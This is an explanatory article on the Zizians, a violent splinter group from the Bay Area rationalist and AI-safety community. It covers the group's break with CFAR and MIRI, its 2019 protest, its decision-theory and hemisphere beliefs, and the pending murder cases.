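# The Zizians: a violent splinter group from the rationalist and AI-risk community

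## The people, the community they came from and the break of 2019

The Zizians are a loose circle of people who gathered around the blogger Ziz LaSota in the San Francisco Bay Area in the late 2010s. Police, prosecutors and journalists have linked the circle to six violent deaths in the United States, three in 2022 and three in 2025. Two of the dead were its associates. An outsider coined the name "Zizians". The people it describes do not use it, and they deny having a clear leader or even being a group.

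Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for ‘Zizian cult' murder case* (2025) put the circle at roughly ten known members and noted that LaSota faced no charge in any of the killings. She is in custody in Maryland, and Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported in November that she will conduct her own defence in a federal gun case. Ramer (2026), in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, reported that Pennsylvania prosecutors had charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, Rita and Richard Zajko. The reporter who writes the newsletter iosphere describes the circle as a "disunited group" of radical vegans who split from the Bay Area's rationalists.

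### The rationalists and the danger from AI

The rationalist community grew from essays on clear thinking that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, began to publish online in the 2000s. His readers gathered on the forum LessWrong and at local meetups. Yudkowsky believed that advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity, and he ran an organisation, now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to research ways of preventing this. He cared about how people reason partly because he found that they struggled to think clearly about the danger and often dismissed it.

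The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began as an attempt to fix that. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to look for a solution, and the first week-long "minicamp" and a longer boot camp took place that summer. CFAR became a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, with a focus on AI safety and other threats to human survival. Its staff and MIRI's knew one another well, and people who came to learn reasoning would soon hear the case for worrying about AI.

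Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation, overlapped with both MIRI and CFAR. Its reasoning strengthened the worry about AI, because if a catastrophe would kill everyone and prevent all the lives that might have followed, even a small reduction in its probability could outweigh almost anything else a talented person might do. Somebody in Alaska or Illinois who accepted this argument had a strong reason to move to the Bay Area, where both organisations had their offices and technology firms paid salaries large enough to live on and give away. But rents were high, and newcomers who wanted to work on AI safety often spent their days in a corporate job to pay for a room.

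### LaSota, the boats and the trucks

LaSota earned a degree in computer engineering from the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, interned at NASA, and started but did not finish a master's at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. She was a keen reader of LessWrong and of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the long fan fiction in which Yudkowsky dramatised his ideas. According to Courthouse News, she moved to the Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI. She also kept a blog, *Sinceriously*. *The Zizians*, a hostile document written after the 2019 protest by the pseudonymous Apollo Mojave, describes the blog's early posts as self-improvement advice on motivation and habits.

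Much of what is public about the next three years comes from one participant, Gwen Danielson. In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, a first-hand account from 2026, Danielson recalls meeting LaSota at LessWrong meetups in Berkeley in 2016. Danielson was living on a sailboat to save on housing. In January 2017 LaSota offered to pay the docking costs in return for a place on board, and a couple of months later the two had the idea of a small fleet, which they named the Rationalist Fleet, to house people working on AI safety and in effective altruism. They reasoned that people who no longer had to earn enough for Bay Area rent could spend those hours on that work instead.

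The boats took up the group's time instead. The group bought a Second World War-era tugboat named *Caleb* and sailed it from Alaska to Pillar Point Harbor, south of San Francisco. They could not keep up with the maintenance and eventually abandoned the boat. In 2019 Danielson shut the project down and turned to designing off-grid vehicles where people could live and do intellectual work.

Accounts of LaSota's character in the boat years differ sharply. Danielson remembers a kind person who was a little cynical about human nature but determined to find ways to cooperate even with the people she was cynical about. A commenter under the same post objected that LaSota's own blog describes her threatening to kill Danielson, and meaning it, during an argument about money while the two were alone on the water. Mojave saw the blog grow steadily more bitter as the fleet failed. Danielson writes as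 a friend and Mojave as an enemy, so the blog is better evidence than either account, and on the commenter's reading it does not fit Danielson's portrait very well.

At the harbour, the group also met Curtis Lind, an elderly man who kept a boat there. Danielson met him in late 2017, lived on his boat for most of 2018, and calls him a friend and minor mentor. When members of the group moved into trailers and converted box trucks, Lind offered them space on a lot he owned in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco. A dispute over unpaid rent followed, and the first of the six deaths took place on that lot.

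### How the break came about

LaSota's relationship with CFAR broke down gradually. Salamon, by then one of CFAR's leaders, tried to keep her out of a fellowship because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events. One of those beliefs was that the two halves of a brain can hold different values and genders. A committee overruled Salamon, and LaSota attended. After more of CFAR's staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting her.

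CFAR's public statements imply that by the autumn of 2019 the exclusion also covered Danielson. *Westminster Woods Protest*, a publicly editable wiki page, reproduces CFAR's statement to the San Francisco Chronicle that it had asked two of the four eventual protesters to stay away from its events because of "prior erratic behavior". A CFAR staff member added that three of the four had attended a workshop, and that the two who were banned were close to each other.

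LaSota and her associates had come to regard CFAR and MIRI as corrupt. They accused both organisations of discriminating against trans women. They also said that MIRI had used donors' money to pay off a former employee who had accused people there of statutory rape and a cover-up. They further objected that the search for an AI friendly to humans ignored the welfare of animals. In a brief reply at the time, a CFAR staff member wrote that most of the complaints were false or hard to follow, and that some people were looking into them.

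That general denial is CFAR's answer on the treatment of trans women, and no outside finding has settled the question. The accusation about money has drawn much more discussion, all informal. In the comments under Danielson's post, one writer said that the former employee had harassed MIRI's people for more than six months, impersonated them and sent police to their homes, and that MIRI paid a fairly small sum to make it stop. By this account, the sexual allegation was false and was one of several means of attack. Another commenter said someone had told him around 2016 that an employee left, failed to get the job back and then demanded the return of past donations, until the parties reached a legal settlement. A third recalled looking through MIRI's public tax filings and concluding that the payment was between $20,000 and $60,000.

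None of these commenters spoke for MIRI, and most of what they wrote is hearsay. Both camps agree that a payment was made but disagree about what it was for. Danielson, who helped publicise the charge, still holds that MIRI paid to cover up an accusation, but expresses "no strong opinion" on whether the alleged abuse, the gravest part of the charge, took place. That is a considerable retreat from the protesters' original position.

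The sum was small but caused a lot of anger, partly because of MIRI's own decision theory. Yudkowsky's readers commonly took that theory to mean that a rational agent never pays a blackmailer, since a reputation for refusing removes the motive to try. Critics who read it that way saw the settlement as a betrayal of doctrine. MIRI's defenders in the same thread replied that the organisation had never promised not to pay. They added that a blackmailer who gives up half a year for less than a programmer's salary has made a loss, so the payment gave nobody a reason to copy him. Others in the thread disputed this calculation, saying that a person who is unwell and out of work may have little to lose.

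The dispute over animals was more about aims than facts. In Mojave's summary, the circle thought that utilitarian ethics had already answered the main moral questions and that the answer was uncompromising veganism. Research into what "human values" are then looked like an excuse for not acting on that answer, since an AI that faithfully served the wishes of meat-eaters might preserve the slaughter of animals forever. Danielson is still vegan but has withdrawn a related charge, that MIRI was hastening dangerous AI, and now credits the organisation with making AI safety a widely known concern.

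In 2018 CFAR apologised for mishandling allegations of repeated consent violations against one person, and disbanded the panel of three volunteers that had advised against a ban. This separate case does not support the circle's particular accusations, but it does show that CFAR's handling of complaints had failed at least once.

### The protest at Westminster Woods

CFAR held reunions for its workshop alumni. Its *January Newsletter* describes an earlier one as the largest yet, with 180 alumni and friends spending a few days in the woods for talks, s'mores and a water slide. The November 2019 reunion was due to open at Westminster Woods, a retreat near Occidental in Sonoma County. According to a commenter who was on the way there that day, LaSota and her companions had bought tickets a few days before, which CFAR cancelled and refunded. Danielson had prepared talks anyway, on psychology,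 building vehicles to live in, and what was wrong with the community.

At 3:36 a.m. on 15 November, LaSota sent a mass email to people at CFAR and MIRI accusing the organisations of ethical breaches. It contained the phrase "If you do not want to die with this plague consuming our world", which could be read as a threat on its own, although the full sentence is an appeal to return to the ideals behind the two institutions.

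Later that day four people arrived: LaSota, Danielson, Emma Borhanian and Alexander Leatham, whom friends call Somni. *Westminster Woods Protest* gives the fullest public description, drawing on the police incident report and newspaper coverage, but an AI system wrote most of its text, so the small details deserve some caution. By its account, the four blocked the entrance and exit with a box truck, a shuttle bus and a Toyota Prius. They wore black hooded robes and Guy Fawkes masks, and some carried walkie-talkies, a body camera and pepper spray. Staff at the site told the police that one of them might have a gun, but officers found none. The police response included a SWAT team, an armoured vehicle and a helicopter, and officers used an armoured vehicle to shelter about two dozen children who were there for a separate event.

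The circle accused CFAR employees of "swatting" them, which means making a false emergency report to send armed police after someone. But the incident report attributes the alarm to staff at the conference centre, and Danielson agrees that the people they met on arrival worked for the camp, not CFAR. The commenter who was driving there guessed that CFAR had warned the camp about unstable people who might turn up, and that the robes and masks then frightened the staff. If so, the staff made the report by mistake, out of fear.

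Danielson also disputes that there was a blockade, saying that people could and did walk past the trucks, and that the protesters had not known children would be there and stayed about 300 feet from the buildings, across a creek.

Accounts also conflict on what the four did once the police arrived. A sheriff's spokeswoman said that they would not cooperate and that officers needed fingerprints to identify them. Mojave, citing eyewitnesses, wrote that protesters screamed at the police, and suggested, while admitting this was speculation, that LaSota's reading of decision theory, on which one must never surrender to coercion, played an important part. When a commenter put the same idea to Danielson, Danielson rejected it, writing that neither Danielson nor LaSota had been arrested before and that they were following advice from lawyers on YouTube to say almost nothing, sign nothing and ask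 for an attorney. That explanation is plausible for the silence but less plausible for the screaming, if it happened.

Accounts differ on the number of protesters. Mojave counted five masked figures and said that the police let the fifth go without charge. *Westminster Woods Protest* also mentions a fifth person, who claimed to be a journalist and was briefly detained by officers. Later reporting traces the supposed fifth protester to a maintenance worker on the grounds who police believed had a hatchet. The journalist and the maintenance worker may well have been two different people, each of whom the police took for a protester. All the accounts agree that four people were arrested, and Danielson's also names four participants. Mojave's fifth masked figure is probably an error, which is a reason for caution about other details in that document that its author did not witness.

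### The courts and the name

The first charges included felony child endangerment, false imprisonment and conspiracy, along with misdemeanours such as trespassing, resisting arrest and wearing a mask while committing a crime. Within four days the district attorney had reduced some of the felonies, and bail for some defendants fell from $50,000 to $10,000.

The protesters brought a federal civil rights suit against Sonoma County. They alleged wrongful arrest and excessive force, and said jail staff had withheld medication and mocked them for being transgender. Danielson has also alleged sexual assault and torture in custody. The court dismissed the suit, so these claims remain allegations.

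The criminal case continued after the group that staged the protest had broken up. Danielson, who prefers the pronoun "they", left the others in March 2022, moved across the country and returned to face the charges in 2025. By Danielson's account, a judge ruled that August that there was too little basis to try them for child endangerment and false imprisonment, and accepted that they had not known about the children beforehand. In April 2026 Danielson pleaded no contest to the remaining misdemeanours of trespassing, conspiracy, wearing a mask and resisting arrest. A no-contest plea accepts a conviction without admitting guilt, and Danielson still maintains that the protest broke no law, but regrets how they carried it out. Danielson wrote that LaSota's charges from that day were still open.

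The consequences came faster inside the rationalist community. LessWrong's moderators deleted comments by LaSota and Danielson and banned both for three months, citing aggressive behaviour. They explicitly declined to judge the accusations against CFAR. Danielson reports death threats and blackmail attempts in the same period. Mojave's document also appeared then. In it, Mojave called the circle "Zizians" and a cult, and counted at least nine people around LaSota. The stated purpose was to warn people, especially AI safety researchers, against joining.

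Mojave wrote the warning before any of the six violent deaths, so hindsight about them did not influence it, though it already blamed LaSota in large part for an associate's suicide. But Mojave was an open opponent and relied partly on unnamed informants, and Danielson calls the document a smear that most of the press has repeated as fact. "Nothing was a cult during the time I was present," Danielson writes. Danielson's account ends in March 2022, eight months before the first of the six deaths, and Danielson did not know most of the people in the later news reports. One of them was Ophelia Bauckholt, a German mathematics graduate and Wall Street trader who became interested in the rationalists after attending a CFAR event in 2019, the year CFAR and LaSota's circle finally broke with each other.

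## What the group's writings argue and what witnesses say it practised

LaSota gave her side of that break on her blog. In the post *Net Negative* she recalls a 2016 CFAR workshop on AI strategy, from memories she describes as "old" and "frayed". In the comments she applies her theories to the quarrel that followed. The comments are unsigned, but several are plainly hers. Much of what outsiders believe about her ideas comes from Mojave's hostile document, and readers can check parts of it against her post.

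By LaSota's account, lecturers at the workshop mentioned that most people who try to do something about AI will probably make matters worse. She feared she was one of them and asked a senior figure, who said yes. LaSota calls this figure Person A, and a commenter identifies her as Anna Salamon. LaSota then offered to let Person A and two others judge her. If at least two of the three decided she would do net harm, she would leave the rationalists for good, live quietly in another city and stop trying to improve the world. Person A thought LaSota would most likely do a little good but gave more weight to the worst outcomes, while LaSota cared mainly about the small chance of an enormous success. By the end of the week they had settled on a course of "circling", a group exercise in talking openly about feelings.

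LaSota's account is that she answered questions she found intrusive because she was weighing her privacy against the fate of the world. Salamon may remember the week differently.

### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

Secondary accounts disagree about which decision theory LaSota relied on. Mojave names functional decision theory, the work of Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, while others name its predecessor, timeless decision theory. LaSota uses the word "timeless" in the post and the abbreviation "TDT" in the comments, and mentions functional decision theory in neither. Under both theories, an agent should choose as if setting the policy that others predict it will follow, so the difference matters little here.

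She writes that in 2016 she didn't really believe the theory applied between humans. In the later comments, though, she describes using it to decide whether to publish her accusations.

The usual introduction to these theories is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the player to take that box alone. The player may take the opaque box or both. A causal decision theorist, who considers only what the choice can cause, takes both, since the money is already in place and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. But players who reason like this nearly always find the opaque box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, those who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average and those who take both get $11,000.

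Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* defended taking one box by extending the diagrams that causal theorists use. It added a way to represent computations whose results are correlated although neither causes the other, as when two calculators show the same answer to the same sum. The player's decision is one such computation, and the predictor has in effect already run it. The player should therefore ask which result would be best, given that it determines both the prediction and the choice. Two agents who reason this way would cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

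### From one box to "never surrender"

A threat can have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Suppose that someone who yields to a threat loses 10 and someone who fights loses 100. A person who considers only the moment of the threat will yield. Now suppose that the threatener can read people's policies in advance, and threatens everyone who would yield but only 5% of those who would refuse. Refusing is then the better policy, because refusers lose 5 on average while yielders always lose 10, even though the few refusers who are threatened lose 100 instead of 10.

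The advantage of refusing depends entirely on the threatener choosing not to threaten refusers, and it disappears once they face a threat more than 10% of the time. If the threat comes regardless of a person's policy, the refuser loses 100 and the yielder loses 10.

According to Mojave, the Zizians hold that surrender is never valid, and they talk of "collapsing the timeline", which seems to mean making a bad future impossible by being someone who would fight in it. LaSota uses the same image in her comments, writing that she prepares herself emotionally to live through the timeline she intends to "collapse" before the true one.

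But the flat rule against surrender is Mojave's wording, and LaSota's claim in *Net Negative* is narrower. She reasoned at the workshop that if the right thing were always to surrender, the right thing would always lose, and so "Deterrence was necessary." Her argument still allows surrender in some cases. She had also just threatened only Salamon's reputation, telling her that if Salamon tried to push her out of the community, LaSota would write a post saying that Salamon thought her bad for the world because she was trans. LaSota goes further in the comments, where she faults MIRI's leaders for not working out which moral lines they would die to defend.

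Mojave objects that the group applied the idea everywhere, without considering whether it had the power to hurt the other side in a fight. The worked example suggests a more basic problem, which is that the other side may not be responding to anyone's policy at all, and the police mostly are not. Officers went to Westminster Woods because staff had reported a possible gun, and they would have answered that call whatever the people at the gate believed about decision theory. When some trespassers resist, police forces send more officers rather than stop enforcing the law against trespass.

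A landlord's lawsuit is less clear-cut. The tenant's policy can make some difference, because a landlord who knows that a tenant will fight every claim to the end may write off the debt or refuse to let to that tenant in the first place. But most landlords find out too late. Unlike a blackmailer, who gains nothing by carrying out a threat against someone who will not pay, a landlord can ask a court to order payment or eviction. It is therefore worth suing even a stubborn tenant, and Curtis Lind did sue the group for back rent.

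A defender of refusal could reply that if people yield whenever a threat looks unconditional, threateners will learn to make their threats look that way, so the refuser has to hold firm even when it seems hopeless. LaSota comes close to saying this in her discussion of Death in Damascus, an old story that decision theorists use as a puzzle. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had an appointment with him all along. LaSota argues that by reacting, the man gave fate "levers" to control him. To avoid this, she writes, one must sometimes behave like a driver who goes straight on in a game of chicken, even against a universe with no visible driver.

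But chicken needs a second driver who can see the car coming and may swerve. Without one, driving straight deters no one, and the refuser loses the 100. LaSota adds that people should sometimes trust their prior beliefs about what kind of world this must be over the evidence of their actual situation. Someone who follows that advice will find it very hard to notice when a policy of deterrence has failed.

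### Hemisphere theory

The main source for LaSota's theory of psychology is Mojave's summary. In this theory, a person consists of "core" and "structure". The core chooses a strategy and is what matters morally. Structure is everything that follows from that strategy, such as skills and the outward parts of an identity. In this theory, each half of the brain also has its own core, which is a complete person with its own values and gender.

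According to the group's writings, most cores are "nongood": a filter in the mind blocks them from full effort on anything except their own survival or their offspring. Occasionally the filter breaks, which produces a "good" core, capable of real altruism. Nobody can change their core. A person with one good core is "single good" and a person with two is "double good".

Mojave reports that about 95% of people are nongood, 5% single good and 0.25% double good, and that LaSota seems to treat the two cores as independent. These figures are inconsistent with independence. If 5% of cores are good, 0.25% of people have two good cores (0.05 × 0.05), but 9.5% have exactly one (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), almost twice the stated share, and 90.25% have none. If 5% of people were single good, only about 0.07% would be double good. Mojave probably confused the share of cores with the share of people. LaSota gives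 no percentages in *Net Negative*, and none of these figures is based on measurement.

LaSota does use the categories themselves, calling Yudkowsky "single good" and implying that she is one of the "double goods". In another comment she claims "a monopoly on paths to victory for good in this world", on the grounds that nobody else near the AI problem even claims to be purely good. This supports Mojave's statement that she placed herself in the top category. Only Mojave, relying partly on a blogger named Jay, reports that LaSota told nearly all her recruits that they were single good, which would have given her moral authority over them.

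The theory's biology is weak. A LessWrong essay, *Two hemispheres*, traces the theory to popular misconceptions about the left and right brain. Each eye, for example, sends signals to both halves of the brain, and one reader of the essay thought the circle's ignorance of this was typical of its understanding of neurology.

LaSota told Salamon that she had once been excited about tulpas, second personalities that some people deliberately cultivate, because she might be able to replace herself with an ideal servant of the good. She gave up the idea when she learned it would take about a year. According to PinkNews' *Who are the Zizians* (2025), which cites the Independent, Danielson believed that every person contains several personalities.

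"Debucketing" is the circle's word for becoming aware of the two people in one's head. Some accounts use it more broadly, for shedding society's constraints on one's moral ideals. According to Mojave, LaSota told people who thought they were good that their other half was evil, and people who thought they were amoral that half of them was a saint. She did the same with gender, telling trans recruits that their other half was cis and cis recruits that theirs was trans. Only LaSota claimed she could see these hidden halves, so recruits who accepted the theory had to take her word for what was in them. Even Mojave leaves open whether the process reveals a second personality or creates one.

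### Animals, hell and punishment

LaSota was vegan before she became a rationalist. She came to LessWrong through Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, and when she learned about powerful AI, her first concern was how to make it benefit all sentient life. In *Net Negative* she calls people who eat meat "flesh-eating monsters" and doubts that humans who are indifferent to animals could build a good universe. She says she once considered siding with those who would rather see the world destroyed than let it become a hell for most of its inhabitants, but decided to try to save it.

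Mojave presents the circle's ethics as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, in which only pleasure and pain count. But LaSota writes in a comment, "I'm not a Benthamite," and complains of a "smear site". In the post itself, she says she disagreed with Bentham about pleasure as a summary of all value. She uses him as an example of someone who foresaw most later moral progress, including concern for animals. In her view, anyone who was trying at all could have done the same, so people who go along with their society's morality have no excuse.

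Mojave also claims that LaSota valued insects about as highly as humans, but LaSota's story of four ants in a bathtub, which Mojave quotes as proof, does not show this. LaSota says she did not know whether ants had feelings, and she killed them to avoid being late for work, reasoning that her work might matter more to the world than four ants. She made herself imagine being crushed as she did it. She was unusually scrupulous about ants, but she plainly did not value them as she would have valued four people.

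She had concluded that ordinary morality was so corrupt that the safest way to keep her values was to think of herself as a villain. She called herself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*, and told Salamon that willingness to betray one's own side for the sake of sentient beings was an underrated virtue. Later she claimed the word "good" for herself, and in a passage that Mojave quotes, she refused to let people who accept meat-eating define it.

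The threat of punishment comes from the pamphlet for the 2019 protest, which Mojave transcribes. The pamphlet argues that extinction and utopia are not the only outcomes AI could bring. Another is an unjust "singleton", a single power in control of the whole future, and the pamphlet denies that the end of scarcity would remove every motive for preying on others. It then says "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". Mojave takes "those who would build it" to mean anyone who works towards advanced AI without being vegan. That is a fair guess given how LaSota writes about meat-eaters, although the pamphlet does not say so explicitly. Mojave also asserts that LaSota privately favoured "Nuremberg Trials" for eating meat, to take place after AI had transformed the world, but admits that none of LaSota's published posts confirms this.

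Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong user who posted it, is a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. The AI would do this because people today might foresee the punishment and help, so a firm policy of ignoring such threats removes its reason to punish them.

LaSota told Salamon that she was suffering from "basilisks", frightening ideas of this general kind, and refused to describe them for fear of doing harm. Mojave suggests that LaSota cured her fear by trying to become a basilisk herself. This is speculation about her state of mind, but the line about hell does resemble a basilisk, since it also threatens people now with punishment later for what they help to build.

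### Sleep, isolation and new names

Some animals sleep with one half of the brain at a time. NeuWrite San Diego's *Half Asleep* (2017) describes an experiment with ducks sleeping in a row. The birds at the ends spent more time in half-brain sleep than those in the middle, kept their outer eye open for danger, and responded to a simulated attack within a fraction of a second. Humans cannot normally do this, and critics call the circle's version sleep deprivation. Mojave grants that a weak form may be possible, but describes the circle's version as a disorienting state that depends on exhaustion, leaves people falsely feeling rested, and makes them easier to persuade that they are two people.

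It is uncertain how the circle practised the method. A commenter under *Two hemispheres* pointed out that Mojave's document is the only publicly available evidence for it. The commenter added that Slimepriestess, a blogger who has spoken publicly about the group, said in an interview that the document's author had made the exercise up. If she is right, the most widely known description of the group's best-known practice is partly invented.

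In 2018 Maia Pasek, a blogger who had been in contact with LaSota, died by suicide. Mojave, citing someone "familiar with the matter", says that LaSota had led sessions in which Pasek dwelt on suicidal impulses while disoriented, and that Pasek then used half-brain sleep in place of real sleep and probably suffered a breakdown. An acquaintance's description of Pasek fits less easily with that account. The acquaintance says Pasek was about thirty, had worked in Japan, lived mostly with other rationalists and knew LaSota mainly online.

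LaSota later blogged that Pasek had not performed the practice correctly. She also reportedly defended it to Salamon, pointing to Pasek's death as proof that it worked. Together, these remarks suggest that LaSota thought the practice was powerful enough to be dangerous, and in neither did she deny that it played a part in the death. This gives some support to Mojave's account, but it doesn't show what happened in the sessions, and Mojave also describes suicidal impulses that Pasek already had.

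Mojave writes that LaSota urged recruits to leave trusted friends, family and partners, and quotes Jay's complaint that LaSota tried to break up a happy marriage so that one partner could spend more time saving the world. Later events partly fit this account. By press accounts, Bauckholt and another young associate cut off all contact with their friends, in autumn 2023 and May 2024, years after Mojave's warning. But a CFAR employee described the trans women whom LaSota sought out as already vulnerable and isolated, so the circle may have attracted lonely people as well as making them lonelier. Danielson's father was still involved after the 2019 arrests. The Advocate, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that he feared his daughter was on a dangerous path but helped to pay the legal bills and hoped the trouble would pass.

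Members also took on new identities. Mojave says that they named each hemisphere of their brains, that newcomers had to become vegan to stay, and that LaSota always wore dark robes. They called their enemies "vampires" and the unenlightened majority "zombies". None of this is sinister in itself, and many subcultures have odd clothes and private words.

Danielson's denial that the early circle was a cult deserves more weight than the press has usually given it, because Mojave's account of LaSota's ethics is wrong where it can be checked against LaSota's own post.

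Few witnesses are independent of each other. For Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with several such groups, including the Zizians. Brennan is also a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Such closeness helps people talk frankly, but it also means that two witnesses who agree may have spent years discussing their accounts with each other.

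### From belief to motive

In the most violent passage of *Net Negative*, LaSota recalls telling Salamon that she was confident of beating her in a fight. Salamon asked how it would go, and LaSota described, blow by blow, how she would kill her if the future of everything depended on it. When Salamon asked what would come next, LaSota said she guessed she would cry. The passage suggests that by 2016 she could picture killing in detail if she imagined the stakes to be high enough. But she was answering a hypothetical question from someone whose judgement of her she had asked for, and she writes that answering it hurt her.

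LaSota writes in the comments that she obviously wouldn't intentionally kill anyone else who claimed to be purely good, if the claim were true. This remark is similarly ambiguous, since it leaves open whether she would kill other people. But she makes it as an aside to a comparison with *Star Wars*, and she names no target.

Posts like this one can show which ideas were available to LaSota's readers before the first of the six deaths, in 2022. To use them as evidence of a motive for any particular killing, prosecutors would need to show that the accused had read them, believed them and acted on them. That would require private messages, confessions or testimony about the days beforehand. Danielson, who had left by then, cannot give such testimony, and those who stayed have lawyers and good reason to be careful about what they say. Michelle Zajko, however, wrote a twenty-page "Open Letter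 to the World", dated 9 March 2025, which her attorney gave to the Associated Press. "You, the public, are being lied to," she wrote. WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group* reports that she also defends LaSota in the letter and denies killing her parents.

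## The six deaths and what the court cases show

Prosecutors have charged five people with murder over the deaths: Michelle Zajko, Alexander Leatham, Suri Dao, Maximilian Snyder and Teresa Youngblut. No court has convicted any of them of a killing, so most public accounts of who did what are still allegations.

Courthouse News has linked the circle to "six murders", but only four of the dead were outsiders whom people from the circle allegedly killed: Richard and Rita Zajko, Curtis Lind and the Border Patrol agent David Maland. The other two, Emma Borhanian and Ophelia Bauckholt, were associates of the circle. Lind shot Borhanian while, prosecutors say, she and her friends were trying to kill him. Bauckholt died in a gunfight with Border Patrol agents.

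### The attack on Lind and Borhanian's death

Lind's tenants allegedly stopped paying rent during the Covid-19 pandemic and put locks on trailers he meant for other people. When he sued them for the unpaid rent, one of them allegedly brandished a knife, and Lind began to carry a pistol. He then obtained an eviction order. According to Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025), which draws on nearly 1,000 pages of court documents and transcripts, the attack came two days before the eviction was due.

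Prosecutors say that on the morning of 13 November 2022 Dao asked Lind, who was 80, to help with a water leak. They allege that when he came, Dao and Borhanian stabbed him repeatedly and Leatham drove a sword through his chest. Lind shot at them, killing Borhanian and wounding Leatham. Lind survived but lost the sight of one eye. Dao and Leatham face charges of murdering Borhanian, attempting to murder Lind, and aggravated mayhem, which means deliberately causing someone permanent disability or disfigurement.

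Dao and Leatham were charged with murder over their friend's death, although Lind fired the shot and nobody suggests that they wanted her dead. Courthouse News (2025) reported the prosecution's theory that the two were responsible for her death. Press accounts usually attribute the charge to the felony murder rule, under which someone who takes part in a dangerous felony can be guilty of murder if a person dies as a result, even if nobody intended the death.

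California applies the felony murder rule only when one of the criminals does the killing. When the intended victim kills someone, prosecutors rely on a closely related doctrine called provocative act murder. They must show that the defendants did something dangerous enough to provoke a deadly response, and that the victim responded reasonably. In People v. Concha (2009), the California Supreme Court held that people who try to murder someone can be guilty of murder when that person kills one of them in self-defence.

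The order of events is therefore crucial. If Lind fired after his tenants had begun to stab him, as he said, he was defending himself and the surviving attackers may be legally responsible for Borhanian's death. If he fired first, the charges are much harder to prove. Prosecutors said Lind was the sole eyewitness, according to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025), and he is now dead. American courts generally do not let a jury hear a dead witness's formal statements to the police unless the defence has had a chance to question him, so Lind's death may have weakened the case considerably.

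Prosecutors allege, as aggravating factors, that the attackers planned the crime, chose a particularly vulnerable victim and took advantage of his trust. The timing suggests that the eviction was the motive, but most tenants facing eviction do not try to kill their landlord. The argument LaSota made on her blog against surrendering to threats might help explain the attack. Prosecutors can prove the charges without mentioning it.

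The defence has said little in public about that morning. Leatham refused to speak to detectives, but in June 2023 she sent a judge a note that included the words "I am innocent. I take no plea deal." When she would not answer at an arraignment in 2025, Judge John Ellis entered a not-guilty plea for her. He also joined the two cases, though Dao objected that a joint trial would be gravely prejudicial.

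Much of the delay since then has come from doubts about whether the defendants are fit to stand trial. The test is whether a defendant can understand the proceedings and help a lawyer, not whether they were sane at the time of the crime. In 2023 the court found Leatham unfit because her autism affected her ability to cooperate with her lawyers, a finding she rejected. After she spent time at a state developmental centre, the court resumed the case in July 2024 but refused to let her represent herself.

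Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) reports that Ellis suspended Dao's case at a December hearing. A medical expert for the defence had reported catatonia and anorexia, and a jail nurse testified that Dao had lost 32 pounds since September. The prosecutor argued that these were medical conditions and that Dao was mentally competent. One of Leatham's lawyers said she was ready for trial, and the court discussed separating the two cases again.

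Leatham has allegedly tried to escape twice. Prosecutors say that two weeks after her arrest she pretended to be asleep in hospital, waited for her guard to go to the bathroom and ran out through an emergency exit. Before a court appearance in February 2023, she allegedly asked for a wheelchair and, when the deputy went to fetch it, ran from the transport vehicle towards a locked fence. In October 2026 a judge added an attempted-escape charge to her case. The trial is now due to start in January 2027.

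Leatham says jail staff have mistreated and tortured her for being transgender. She filed a civil rights complaint against Solano County in August 2024, and Dao's lawyer has said someone should investigate her claims.

### LaSota's disappearance and the deaths of the Zajkos

LaSota had also lived on Lind's lot, according to documents that Open Vallejo obtained. She had faked her own drowning in August 2022, before the attack on Lind, in what looked like a boating accident, and Borhanian had reported it. Police contacted LaSota while investigating the attack, and prosecutors did not charge her.

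Richard and Rita Zajko, aged 72 and 69, died of gunshot wounds at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. State police found their bodies on 2 January 2023 during a welfare check. Investigators concluded, partly from a neighbour's doorbell recording, that the couple had been killed on 31 December.

Later in January, police searched a Philadelphia hotel room for a gun they suspected the killer had used, and found LaSota there, alive. They arrested her for disorderly conduct and interfering with an investigation. There was also a warrant for her in California. A court reduced her bail to $10,000, unsecured, so she could leave without paying anything in advance. She came to court that August but failed to appear in December 2023, and stayed out of custody for more than a year.

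On 24 June 2026, three and a half years after her parents' deaths, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with two counts of first-degree murder. Ramer reported that the authorities do not believe she acted alone. In her open letter the year before, Zajko had denied killing her parents.

Press accounts contain little about Zajko's state of mind. She began talking to LaSota in 2022, and the two reportedly bonded over Borhanian's death and a wish for justice. That may explain why Zajko was close to the circle in the weeks before her parents died, but it is not a motive for killing them. The hotel search is also weak evidence against LaSota, because it places her where police were looking for the gun some time after the deaths, not at the house.

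### The killing of Lind

Lind, who was 82, was due to testify against Leatham and Dao in April 2025. On the afternoon of 17 January someone stabbed him to death outside his property in Vallejo. Prosecutors allege that Snyder, a 22-year-old who had studied computer science at Oxford, lay in wait for Lind and killed him to prevent him from testifying.

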